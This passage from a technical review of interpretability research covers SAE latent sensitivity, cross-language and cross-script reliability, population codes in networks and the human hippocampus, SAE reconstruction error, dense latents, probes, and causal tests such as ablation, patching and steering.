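A *TopK SAE* controls sparsity with a rule instead of a penalty. It scores every latent, keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero, along with any negative scores among the $k$. An active latent's output can therefore drop to zero without any change in its own score, if enough other latents' scores rise above it.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied how this affects sensitivity, which they defined as the probability that a latent active on a text is still active on a paraphrase of it. They trained SAEs of three sizes on the small language model GPT-2, with three values of $k$ for each size, and averaged the sensitivity of the less common latents.

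| Number of active latents, $k$ | Sensitivity of less common latents | Texts with a very close cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 27% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 54% |

The last column gives the share of texts on which the last latent included and the first one excluded had scores less than 0.01 apart. The averages stayed between 57 and 59 percent when the size of the SAE changed but $k$ did not. Reconstruction error fell as $k$ increased, so a researcher who judged the SAEs by that error would have chosen the ones with the least reliable latents.

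The paraphrase was much more likely to silence latents just above the cutoff on the original text than latents far above it. Those closest to the cutoff dropped out 94 percent of the time, and those furthest above it dropped out 0.6 percent of the time. One latent ranked 128th, the last place that qualified, and fell to 155th after a rewording that kept the sentence's content.

These results seem to contradict two others. Tian and colleagues found that SAEs with more active latents had higher average sensitivity, and Chanin and colleagues found the same for first-letter latents. The definitions may explain the difference. Huang and colleagues count a latent as lost only if it was active on the original text. A larger $k$ includes latents that barely qualify, and a paraphrase easily removes those. With a smaller $k$, some of them would have been inactive on both versions, so they would not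 have counted as losses. The score can therefore fall because the SAE has added unstable responses, even if its strong responses are as stable as before. Reporting sensitivity separately for strong and weak activations would show whether the strong responses had also become less stable.

Two features of the design also limit the results. The "rare" latents were active on 0.5 to 5 percent of inputs, and the averages left out anything rarer. Many interesting latents are active on only one token in ten thousand, so they would have been excluded. For the paraphrase tests, the researchers averaged GPT-2's activations over a whole text before passing them to the SAE, whereas people usually read latents one token at a time.

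Huang and colleagues also tried to repair the problem by adding a term to the training loss that penalises the SAE when a latent that is active on a text doesn't stay clearly above its closest competitors on the paraphrase. On 1,712 new pairs of texts, this raised the sensitivity of less common latents from 46.7 to 55.5 percent with almost no change in reconstruction error, but these latents still disappeared in more than four cases out of ten. In SAEs for other models, the same method gained 1.7 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B and lost 0.8 on Gemma 2 9B. Simply forcing a wider gap at the cutoff lowered sensitivity and quadrupled the reconstruction error.

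Adding words to a text can also turn off latents. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) reason that a yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents active on "shovel" should stay active when someone adds "yellow". They note that a TopK SAE can't guarantee this, because once all $k$ places are full, any newly active latent has to displace another. They tested 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each and found that the changes in active latents did not match human judgments of how much the concept had changed. A sensitivity test should therefore include X with ordinary modifiers as well as X alone.

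### The same sentence in another alphabet

Automatic labels rarely mention a language, so a label such as "Olympic athletes" suggests that the latent responds to Olympic athletes in any text the model can read. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. A fixed rule converts text between the two alphabets without loss, so both versions of a sentence have the same words and meaning.

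Karne took 300 sentences from a collection of professional translations, in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. A language model wrote paraphrases, and native speakers checked and corrected them. The latents came from public SAEs for the model Gemma 3 27B, and their labels from Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up latents. For each sentence, Karne selected latents whose labels described content and that were active on both the English original and a Russian paraphrase. These latents should respond to meaning, since the two texts share little else. The table shows how often they were inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

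| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the average for the two forms of Serbian is 30.1 percent, about four times the rate for English paraphrases. Part of this difference comes from how the latents were selected. A latent had to be active on English and Russian versions of a sentence to enter the test, so it was likely to be active on other English and Russian versions too. Karne therefore treats the Serbian figures as upper bounds.

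The comparison between the two alphabets doesn't have this problem, because neither form of Serbian was used in the selection. The miss rates didn't clearly differ at layer 16, but by layer 53 the latents missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin. A latent labelled "Olympic athletes", for example, was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in every form except Serbian in Cyrillic. Meaning can't explain this gap, which Karne attributes to the model being trained on much less Serbian in Cyrillic. Miss rates rise as the likely amount of training text falls, with English lowest, then Russian, then Serbian in Latin letters.

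Karne recorded activations only at the last token of each sentence. A latent for athletes might be active on the skier's name but inactive by the end of the sentence, and this could happen more often in some languages than in others. A related latent may also activate in place of the expected one, as in absorption, but Karne did not examine this. The figures therefore show that a particular latent is unreliable across languages, but they don't show that the model failed to recognise the athlete.

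The Golden Gate Bridge latent was active on Wikipedia sentences in several alphabets, but that doesn't contradict these results, because Templeton and colleagues chose it as a clear example and all of those sentences are about the bridge. CLIP's neurons were more limited. A neuron for positive sentiment responded to images of "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", but Goh and colleagues found no case in which the model connected words in a non-Latin script to their meanings.

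Karne suggests collecting top examples from several languages, or marking latents whose activation differs between equivalent texts, but tested neither. In the meantime, a researcher can translate the inputs of an existing sensitivity test into every language and script in which the label will be used, and report the misses for each. If the researcher can test only English, the label should state that it applies to English text.

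## Measuring what the whole population carries

Chanin and colleagues found no SAE latent that identified a word's first letter as well as a linear probe on the model's full activations. So a property can be easy to read from a population even when no single unit indicates it reliably. In the extreme case, inspecting units one at a time will not reveal the property at all.

### Four hundred weak units

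Suppose X is present in half of all inputs and raises the activation of each of 400 units by 0.2 standard deviations. All other influences on the units act as normally distributed random noise, independent across units. If we look at one unit and set the threshold halfway between its average activations with and without X, we can correctly judge whether X is present in 54 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

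Adding up the activations of $n$ units multiplies the effect of X by $n$ but the spread of the noise by only $\sqrt{n}$. The two cases are then $0.2 \times \sqrt{n}$ standard deviations apart. For 400 units, the gap is 4 standard deviations, and the sum gives the right answer about 98 percent of the time.

Real units usually share some noise. If $d$ is the separation in one unit and every pair of units has a noise correlation of $\rho$, then

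$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{2}\sqrt{\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the fraction of a normal distribution that lies below $z$. The table shows the results for $d = 0.2$.

| Units | Independent noise | Noise correlation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 54% |
| 25 | 69% | 67% |
| 100 | 84% | 76% |
| 400 | 98% | 81% |
| 1,600 | over 99.9% | 83% |

An experimenter would need about 40,000 inputs to distinguish a correlation of 0.01 from zero in a single pair of units, yet it limits accuracy to 84 percent however many units we add. This happens because the shared noise raises or lowers all the units together, just as X does. If X raised half the units and lowered the other half, subtracting one half's responses from the other's would cancel the shared noise, and accuracy with 400 units would return to 98 percent.

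Lists of top examples would hardly help in this case, because X explains about 1 percent of each unit's variance. In a dataset of a million inputs, about 14 of a unit's top 20 would contain X, compared with 10 by chance. If X occurred in only one input in a thousand, about 95 percent of units would have no inputs containing X in their top 20.

The 98 percent figure applies when half of the inputs contain X. If only one input in a thousand contains X and we keep the same threshold on the sum, only about 4 percent of the inputs above that threshold contain X. A population's specificity therefore depends on how rare X is, as a single unit's does.

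### Fitting a decoder and removing the best units

Researchers don't know in advance how much each unit contributes, so they estimate it by fitting a *decoder*, a classifier that takes the activations of all the units and predicts whether X is present. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each unit a weight, adds up the weighted activations and applies a threshold.

The researcher fits the weights on one set of inputs and must measure accuracy on another, because a linear decoder with 400 units can usually fit 300 training examples perfectly even if their labels are random. The two sets should also come from different articles, stories or conversations. Otherwise the decoder may recognise the article instead of X.

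Next, the researcher repeats the fit with random subsets of 10, 50, 100 units and so on, and plots the average accuracy against the number of units. The average can rise gradually either because many units each contribute a little or because one unit carries everything and larger subsets are more likely to include it. To distinguish the two, the researcher plots the accuracy of each subset. If one unit carries everything, the subsets fall into two groups, one near chance and one near full accuracy.

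The third step is to rank the units by how well each one separates the two cases in the training data, remove the best ones and refit the decoder. Without refitting, the decoder could fail because it had put all its weight on one of two nearly identical units, even though a refitted decoder could use the other. The table shows the results these steps would give for three made-up populations of 400 units with independent noise. A strong unit separates the two cases by 4 standard deviations and a weak one by 0.2.

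| Population | Best unit alone | 100 random units, average | All units | All but the best unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 weak units | 54% | 84% | 98% | 98% |
| One strong unit, 399 with no information | 98% | 62% | 98% | 50% |
| One strong unit, 399 weak ones | 98% | 88% | 99.8% | 98% |

In the last row, removing the strong unit hardly changes accuracy, even though that unit alone is as informative as all the others together. Good accuracy after removal shows that the remaining units are sufficient, but not that the removed unit was unimportant. Researchers should therefore report both the accuracy of the unit alone and that of the population without it.

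Finally, the researcher shuffles the labels and repeats the whole procedure many times, including the ranking and removal. With 100 test inputs, guessing scores between 40 and 60 percent about 95 percent of the time, so an accuracy of 58 percent is weak evidence that the decoder does better than guessing. If the inputs come in groups, such as tokens from one article, the researcher should shuffle the labels of whole groups. Shuffling can't detect a confound. If the texts with X are longer than the others, for example, a decoder that reads only length will score higher than every run with shuffled labels. To prevent this, the researcher should match the two sets of texts on length and any other property that might differ.

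### Word meaning in the hippocampus

The best recent evidence for a population code in the human brain comes from the hippocampus, where researchers also find concept cells. A group at Baylor College of Medicine led by Benjamin Hayden and Sameer Sheth recorded 498 neurons in 15 epilepsy patients (Yan and Hayden, 2026, *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons*). The patients listened to six podcasts, which totaled 7,346 words and lasted 47 minutes.

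To measure what each neuron responded to, the researchers started with each noun's embedding, a long list of numbers that the language model GPT-2 computes for a word in its context. They reduced each embedding to 100 numbers and fitted weights to predict the neuron's firing from them. This method has no threshold for a response, so small changes in firing count as well as large ones. Working backwards from the firing of the whole population, they reconstructed many words exactly and came close on nearly all the others.

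For each pair of words, they also measured how much the population's responses differed and how far apart the two embeddings were. The two distances were correlated, which confirmed an earlier result by Melissa Franch and colleagues in the same group. The correlation grew as the researchers included more neurons.

A strictly local code couldn't produce this result. When each word has its own neuron, any two words differ in exactly two neurons, so "cat" is as far from "dog" as from "door". Words can be close only if their patterns overlap. When Yan and Hayden repeated the analysis on simulated concept cells that responded to between 0.2 and 1 percent of words, the correlation was close to zero and did not grow steadily with the number of cells. This comparison is useful, but it depends on how the simulation assigned words to cells. If it assigned them at random, a correlation near zero was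 inevitable, whereas real concept cells often respond to related things, such as two actresses from one television series.

Single neurons responded to words with no obvious connection to one another. The researchers sorted the neurons into 13 groups with similar responses, which they call modules. The top words were closer in meaning than randomly chosen words in only one module, no different from random in eight, and further apart in four. The preferred nouns of single neurons also tended to be further apart in meaning than chance, at cutoffs from the top 10 to the top 100.

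Part of this evidence consists of predictions. To map a neuron's preferences, Yan and Hayden used the fitted weights to predict its response to 50,000 nouns, most of which the patients never heard. These maps had several separate peaks. The method doesn't always produce several peaks, since the maps for simulated concept cells had single narrow ones. A second kind of model, which favoured relying on only a few properties, gave the same results.

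The neurons' preferences also changed significantly from one story to the next in all 15 patients. To test whether the population kept its arrangement of words, the researchers took the nouns that two stories shared and correlated the distances between them in one story with those in the other. The average correlation was 0.21, compared with zero for mismatched words, so some of the arrangement survives, but the agreement is weak. Noise in the recordings must lower the correlation, so the true agreement is probably higher by an unknown amount.

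The formula for pooled units also gives a reason for caution when an analysis combines neurons from different patients. These neurons can't share the moment-to-moment noise that neighbouring neurons in one brain share, so the analysis may overstate how much information the same number of neurons in one hippocampus would carry.

### The same distances in two languages

In *Shared neural geometries for bilingual semantic representations*, the Baylor group studied four patients who had spoken both English and Spanish since early childhood. The patients listened to about two hours of matched stories in each language, read phrases aloud and held unscripted conversations (Yan, 2026, *The tower that never fell*). A few neurons in every hundred responded similarly to a word and its translation, such as "earth" and "tierra", but most had largely unrelated preferences in the two languages. The distances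 between words were nevertheless similar in the two languages, so if two words evoked similar activity in English, their translations tended to do so in Spanish.

A small example shows how both can be true. The table gives two neurons' activations, relative to each neuron's resting rate, for three words and their translations.

| English word | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Spanish word | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
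|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 0 | perro | 0 | 2 |
| cat | 2 | 1 | gato | −1 | 2 |
| door | −1 | 0 | puerta | 0 | −1 |

In English, neuron 1 seems to respond selectively to animals. In Spanish, it responds equally to a dog and a door, while neuron 2 distinguishes the animals from the door. The Spanish points are the English points rotated by 90 degrees, so the distances are the same in both languages, 1 from dog to cat and 3 from dog to door. Yan similarly says that in the real populations, nearly the same neurons contribute to nearly the same degree, but the two languages use rotated "readout axes".

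According to Baylor College of Medicine's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages*, the shared distances also remained when the researchers left the cross-language neurons out of the analysis. The other neurons are therefore enough to produce the shared distances. Leaving neurons out of an analysis can't show what would happen to translation if the patient lost them.

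Sheth suggests that the brain may store meaning in a language-independent format. The preserved distances alone don't establish this, because separate systems can have similar distances too. For example, the distances in mBERT, a multilingual language model, resembled those in the patients' hippocampus, though the two share no neurons. The stronger evidence for a common store is that the same neurons take part in both languages. But if the code is as dense as Yan and Hayden report, almost any two sets of words should involve many of the same neurons. A fixed decoder for animals that worked on the English half of the table would also fail on the Spanish half, so any brain area that uses the hippocampus's output would need some way to adjust for the language.

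Sound may also influence the distances, since many English and Spanish words sound alike. *Single neuron encoding of acoustic and linguistic information in the human hippocampus* (Puffay, Franch and colleagues, 2026) examines both kinds of information in these recordings. Yan reports, however, that the hippocampus depended less than mBERT on surface resemblances such as "universe" and "universo". A test with unrelated languages would help. Gallant Lab's *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations* (2026) reports largely shared representations, with finer differences between the languages, in brain scans of people who read stories in English and Chinese. But a scan averages over many neurons, so it can't show whether single neurons keep their preferences.

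### Why the same region also has concept cells

These results seem hard to reconcile with cells that respond to one person in photographs, drawings and writing. The experiments used different tasks, stimuli and definitions of a response, and each of these differences could explain part of the contrast.

Yan and Hayden favour an explanation based on the task. They think concept-cell experiments encourage a code with dedicated neurons by showing separate items without context. Natural speech presents thousands of concepts in quick succession, which favours neurons that each help represent many of them. They regard concept cells as part of a continuum and don't claim to have refuted them. *Two kinds of memory signals in neurons of the human hippocampus* also stresses the task. Its patients had to remember whether they had seen a word before, and some neurons responded differently to particular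 words when they were repeated, whereas a cell for a word's meaning should have responded to both presentations.

Neurons can keep their selective responses when people read or follow a story. Neuroscience News' *Hippocampal Cells Track Pronouns to Link Them With People* describes a reading experiment by Matthew Self and colleagues in which cells selective for a particular noun became active again at a pronoun, such as "she", that referred to it. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* used two stories about the same person or place. Of the neurons that responded to the person or place, 97 percent responded the same way in both stories. A decoder using all the neurons could identify the person or place but not the story. This population measurement is direct evidence against the idea that concept cells look independent of context only because researchers study them one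 at a time.

Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, offer a partial reconciliation, reporting that separate populations of neurons carry the item and its context, and that memory for an item in context depends on their coordinated activity. Yan and Hayden, by contrast, found neurons in which context changed the response to meaning. About a quarter of the neurons in their study were detectably related to the words only in a model that allowed for interactions between meaning and context.

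The podcast study used the same words for everyone instead of choosing items to drive each cell. A cell that fires for someone the patient knows well would have little to respond to in a stranger's story, so the study mainly measured what neurons do when their preferred item, if they have one, is absent.

Timing could also make a selective cell look less selective. The podcasts contained a word every 0.38 seconds on average, and concept cells take about 0.3 seconds to respond. A cell that responded only to "reindeer" would fire partly during the next word or two, which could have unrelated meanings. How much this matters depends on the time window in which the researchers count impulses.

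The response threshold almost certainly contributes, and it may also have contributed when Valdez and colleagues found a distributed code in similar patients. Yan and Hayden's index of selectivity across words averaged 0.37, on a scale from 0 for a neuron that fires equally to all words to 1 for a neuron that fires to only one. Like the Treves-Rolls index, the index depends heavily on weak responses, which concept-cell studies usually discard.

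Arruda and Quian Quiroga would distrust the weak responses. They criticise another recent study, which reported neurons specific to single episodes, for comparing memory formation and recall on only one trial. Most words in a podcast also occur only a few times. But the regression combines evidence from thousands of different words, so its results don't depend on a reliable response to any one of them.

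Researchers could separate these explanations by recording the same neurons in both settings. They would first find pictures of people and places that drive each neuron, then play a story that mentions those people and places among many ordinary words. Analysing both sessions with and without the threshold would give four results for every neuron. If the threshold is responsible, each analysis should give the same answer for pictures and stories, but the two analyses should disagree with each other. If the task is responsible, the neurons should be selective for the pictures but not in the story, with or without the threshold.

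### What sparse autoencoders leave out

An SAE's latents are also a population, but they may not carry everything that the model's activations do. The difference between the activations $\mathbf{x}$ and the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the SAE's error, which researchers sometimes call its "dark matter". Even a small error can matter. In the example of the 400 weak units, X explained only 1 percent of the variance, so an SAE could explain the other 99 percent and still leave X out completely.

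Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much of an SAE's error a linear map could predict from the original activations. Suppose the activations are a sum of ten features at right angles and the SAE has latents for nine of them. The error is then the part of the activations along the tenth direction, which a linear map can extract. An error that a linear map can't predict has some other cause. For instance, an SAE that drops weak activations but keeps strong ones makes an error that depends nonlinearly on the feature's strength.

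The researchers used public SAEs for two sizes of Gemma 2 and for Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted linear maps on 150,000 activations and tested them on another 97,000. Depending on the SAE, the maps predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the variance of the error. The size of the error at each token was more predictable, with 70 to 95 percent of its variance explained. The reconstructions were about 10 percent too short, which could make the error predictable for a trivial reason. But the predicted error pointed only partly in the same direction as the activations, so this shortening can't explain most of the result.

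In the middle layers, making the SAE wider while keeping the number of active latents about the same reduced the linear part of the error but left the nonlinear part roughly constant. In some other layers, the nonlinear part shrank a little. Larger SAEs also tended to have trouble with the same tokens as smaller ones. If these trends continue, a larger SAE would recover some missing features but still leave part of the activity unexplained.

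Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the linear part, and its labels were about 5 percentage points less accurate. Both differences are modest, but they are consistent with the nonlinear part containing fewer features that an SAE can learn. A better method of choosing the active latents reduced the total error by 3 to 5 percent but hardly changed the nonlinear part.

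The model's later layers depend on both parts of the SAE's error. When the researchers replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model got worse at predicting the next token. Adding back either part of the error improved the predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. This doesn't reveal which properties the error contains.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that Gemma 2 9B SAEs trained on clinical text left a smaller error than general-purpose ones, and that less of this error was linearly predictable. General-purpose SAEs therefore seem to miss some linear features because their latents are spread across too many subjects. A researcher studying a property that matters in one field can reduce this problem by training an SAE on text from that field, but the nonlinear part of the error will remain.

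### Latents that are active on a tenth of all tokens

The sparsity constraint can also hide a common feature, because a latent for something present in half of all inputs uses up some of the allowed activity on each of those inputs. SAEs still learn some *dense latents*, which are active on 10 to 50 percent of tokens. These were hard to interpret, so researchers wondered whether they were accidents of training, and some tried to remove them with extra penalties.

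Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents are an accident of training. They took an SAE for a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed from the model's activations every direction its dense latents spanned, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the retrained SAE learned dense latents again. An accident of training should have produced dense latents in both cases, so the dense latents reflect something in the model's activations.

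Many of the latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies both above and below a middle value. Reading the top examples of only one latent would show the quantity on only one side of that value.

Some dense latents track a token's position in its sentence, paragraph or text. Others distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words such as "the" and "in". Another 21 dense latents near the end of the model promote or suppress next words that begin with a particular letter. A position latent would be hard to recognise from its top examples, because readers look for a shared subject and the examples share only a position.

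The hardest latents to label are those whose meaning seems to depend on the text. In one document, a pair of opposite latents seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, while in another the same pair distinguished healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues suggest that such latents track which idea is currently active, whatever it is. When they pushed the model towards one latent of a pair, a judge could usually match the new text to what that latent had meant in the same document. When the judge used examples from other documents, the match was unclear for 53 to 80 percent of the generated texts. The latents could still represent a general property too abstract for anyone to name. Either way, the top examples pooled from many documents would have no common theme, and a reader would probably discard the latent.

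Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents. They suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features, and that others together cover the right directions, though no single latent matches any one direction. If so, the dense latents would be more informative as a population than their separate labels are.

### Comparing latents with probes

If we know which property we want, we can train a probe on the full activations instead of looking for a latent. The probe can use information that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and it avoids feature absorption. But with only a few dozen labelled examples, a classifier could be easier to train on SAE latents, because it might need only the few that already match the property, while a probe has to estimate thousands of weights.

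Kantamneni and colleagues tested this possibility in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) by comparing classifiers on SAE latents with ordinary classifiers on the activations across a large collection of datasets. They included the conditions in which latents seemed most likely to help: few examples, very unequal class sizes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. The SAE classifiers did better on some datasets. But when the researchers chose the best method for each dataset without looking at the test results, adding SAE classifiers to the options did not consistently improve results.

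This is strong evidence against using SAE latents as the default detector for a known property. It has little bearing on their use for discovery, because a probe can find only what somebody has already named and collected examples of. A researcher can use latents to find out that a model distinguishes some property, then collect examples and train a probe to detect it. If the probe detects 95 percent of cases and the best single latent detects 40 percent, the latent's label is a poor summary of what the model represents about the property. A classifier trained on all the latents can help locate the rest. If it also reaches 95 percent, the property is spread over several latents. If it doesn't, some of the information is probably in the SAE's reconstruction error.

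### Decodable information and the choice of basis

A decoder may also find information that the network never uses. Katlowitz, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Learning and language in the unconscious human hippocampus*, recorded from patients under general anaesthesia and found that information about the meaning of speech could still be decoded from hippocampal neurons. The patients could not follow the speech or answer a question about it, so this information wasn't supporting normal comprehension at the time. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, put a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of claims about a feature. Claims near the top require changing the feature and measuring the effect on the network's behaviour.

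The kind of decoder also affects the result. Consider two rare features stored in one dimension, with activation $h = f_1 - f_2$. Because the features are seldom present together, a ReLU recovers $f_1$ almost perfectly by setting negative values to zero. The best linear decoder predicts $f_1$ as $h/2$ plus a constant, which explains only half of its variance, because the prediction also changes when $f_2$ is present. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a property is absent. A more powerful decoder, however, can recover properties that later units may be unable to extract.

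A different objection is that a code may look distributed only because we measured it along the wrong axes. Suppose that two features are at right angles but lie at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons:

$$a_1 = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad a_2 = \frac{f_1 - f_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Both neurons respond to both features, and we need both neurons to recover either feature. But the direction halfway between the two neurons' axes responds to $f_1$ alone. Shi and colleagues point out that a rotation like this makes neurons polysemantic even when the network has enough dimensions for all its features. Polysemantic neurons are therefore not sufficient evidence of superposition.

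The sum of the 400 weak units is a direction in activation space, so it is also a unit, and it separates the two cases by 4 standard deviations even though X is invisible in each neuron alone. In an artificial network, a unit in the next layer can read a weighted sum of 400 neurons as directly as it can read one neuron, so there is no reason to prefer the neurons' own axes. A researcher who finds that "X is distributed" should say which units it is distributed over, and check whether it is still distributed over the latents of an SAE.

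Nobody can yet run this check properly on the hippocampus. The division into 13 modules was a step toward it, and only one module had top words that were related in meaning. But 13 components are very few for thousands of words. Engels and colleagues trained each of their new SAEs on about 100 million tokens, whereas the podcasts had 7,346 words and the recordings averaged 33 neurons per patient. The hippocampal code for words could be sparse along directions that these recordings are far too small to find.

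## Testing whether the network uses what the responses show

A unit can predict a network's output perfectly without affecting it, like the lamp on Thomas and French's food-serving machine. If two units always have the same activation but the output depends only on the second, we can't tell them apart from their top examples or with a linear probe, however many inputs we record. We can tell them apart by changing each one separately and checking whether the output changes.

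This example comes from *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026), which also proves a general version of the point. Recorded inputs can show how the output varies, but only along the directions in which those inputs make the activations vary. If an intervention pushes the activations in a new direction, two networks that agree on every recorded input can still react in opposite ways. In the paper's own tests, nearly all of a typical push was in directions that the recorded prompts didn't cover, partly because the tests compared at most eleven prompts at a time. To find out whether a network uses a unit, we therefore have to change the unit, or at least calculate from the network's weights what a change would do.

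### Removing, replacing and steering

There are three common interventions, each with its own control.

| Intervention | What the researcher does | What an effect on X shows | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Sets the activation to zero or to its average | The behaviour depends partly on the unit | Ablate random units that are as active on the same inputs and change the network's activations as much |
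| Patching | Replaces the activation with its value on another input | Part of the difference between the two inputs passes through the unit | Patch from an input that has the same X, and patch other units |
| Steering | Sets the activation to a chosen value | Activity along the unit's direction can produce the behaviour | Push equally far along random directions and other latents, at several strengths |

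To ablate an SAE latent, a researcher subtracts its contribution from the model's activations:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{x} - f_i \mathbf{d}_i$$

Everything else stays in place, including the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Zero is a natural value for most latents, but not for every unit. If a neuron's activation always lies between 4 and 6, setting it to zero puts the network in a state it has never been in, and any damage may come from that unfamiliar state. Setting it to 5 instead removes the information the neuron carries about the input but keeps its usual level.

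The matching in the first row matters because most latents are inactive on most inputs. Ablating a random latent will therefore probably do nothing on the test inputs, and any active latent will seem important by comparison. The researcher should also check that the output is still coherent and that the errors concern X in particular.

Finding no effect from ablating a unit is weak evidence that the network doesn't use it. If a later unit responds to whichever of two units is more active, ablating one of them may change nothing, even though ablating both removes the signal.

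Patching avoids unnatural values, since the replacement value occurred on a real input, though perhaps never in combination with the rest of the activations. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, used it on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. The prompts had the form "When Mary and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Each pair of prompts differed only in the names. Munigety ran the model on one prompt, inserted a single component's activation from the other, and measured how far the model's preference between names moved:

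$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{original}}{\text{other prompt} - \text{original}}$$

The components were attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. One head in layer 9 had a recovery of 1.02, so patching it alone changed the preference completely. Another head in the same layer had a recovery of 0.32, and a head in layer 10 had −0.54, so patching that one moved the preference the wrong way. These heads match the ones earlier research on this task identified.

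Groups of latents are harder to transplant. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, gave Gemma 2 9B a passage and a question, then replaced ten influential latents with ten from a different question about the same passage. The model gave the exact answer to the other question 8 percent of the time. Replacing more latents lowered this figure because the output began to lose coherence.

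### Selective units and overall accuracy

In 2018, Morcos and colleagues tested whether the most selective units are also the ones a network depends on most. They ablated units in image networks and found that a unit's class-selectivity index was a poor predictor of how much accuracy the network lost without it. They also found that networks that generalise well to new images depend less on single units than networks that have memorised their training data. They concluded that a network may not need selective units to perform well.

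The choice of measure explains part of this result. Suppose a network sorts images into 1,000 equally common categories and needs a certain unit for only one of them. Ablating that unit could destroy the network's ability to recognise the category, but overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, therefore measured accuracy on each category. They confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to how much overall accuracy falls when it is removed, but found that it predicts the damage to individual categories well. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* later reported that removing the twenty units most important for one kind of scene, such as ski resorts, reduced recognition of that scene to close to chance and hardly affected overall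 accuracy.

If ablating a unit harms a trained network's performance, that network relies on the unit, but a network trained differently might not have needed it. In *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos changed the training loss to discourage selective units. In one small network, they reduced average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, while training for more selectivity made networks less accurate. So the early conclusion holds for what networks need in principle, but a given network can still depend on selective units for particular categories.

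### Pushing latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues ran the best-known steering experiments, on Claude 3 Sonnet. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its highest observed activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. When they set the transport infrastructure latent to five times its observed maximum, the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have.

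With the latent for errors in code set to three times its maximum activation, the model read a correct program and predicted an error message. At minus five times the maximum, it read a program with a misspelled variable and predicted the result the program would have given without the mistake. When the prompt also contained a marker for a new line of code, the model rewrote the program correctly, though this depended on details of the prompt. With another latent, which is active on functions that add numbers, set to five times its maximum, the model answered 3 when asked about a function that multiplies 1 by 2.

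These results are good evidence that the labels are related to the latents' effects. The researchers derived the labels from texts that activated the latents and steered on prompts where the latents were inactive, so the method didn't guarantee that the effects would fit the labels.

Steering experiments are much weaker evidence about what the latents do in ordinary use. Suppose a latent's activation $a$ never exceeds 1 on real text, and a later unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - 5)$, so that it always outputs 0 there. Steering the latent to 10 makes the later unit output 5, which reveals a connection that the model never uses on real text.

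A large push also affects other features. If a neighbouring feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the latent's, steering the latent to its normal maximum shifts the reading along the neighbour's direction by 0.2 times that maximum. Steering to ten times the maximum shifts it by twice the maximum, which could be more than the neighbour ever reaches in ordinary use, so the change in behaviour may come from the neighbour. Negative values of the latent never occur in ordinary use. A more natural test of the code-error latent would be to set it to zero on a program with a bug and see whether the model still detects the bug.

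Guo and colleagues tested how well the effects of small pushes predict those of larger ones. They used SAEs for four models (GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B), and calculated the effect of a very small push from the *gradient*, the rate at which the output changes with each activation. For pushes scaled to a latent's maximum activation, the gradient predicted the direction of the effect in nearly all cases. At five times that size, the effect per unit of push differed from the prediction by more than half in most cases. Nobody has published such a comparison for the Claude latents, but inferring the effect of a normal activation from a push of five or ten times the maximum is probably just as unreliable. A steering experiment is more informative if it includes values the latent reaches on real text and shows that the effect grows steadily from there.

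### Selective latents with small effects

Munigety also trained a small SAE on GPT-2's activations at the last token of 2,000 prompts about giving. For each of the 16 names in the prompts, a latent's activation averaged 30 to 52 when that name was the right answer and 0 to 7 when it was the giver's name. A researcher who looked only at responses would have little reason to doubt the labels.

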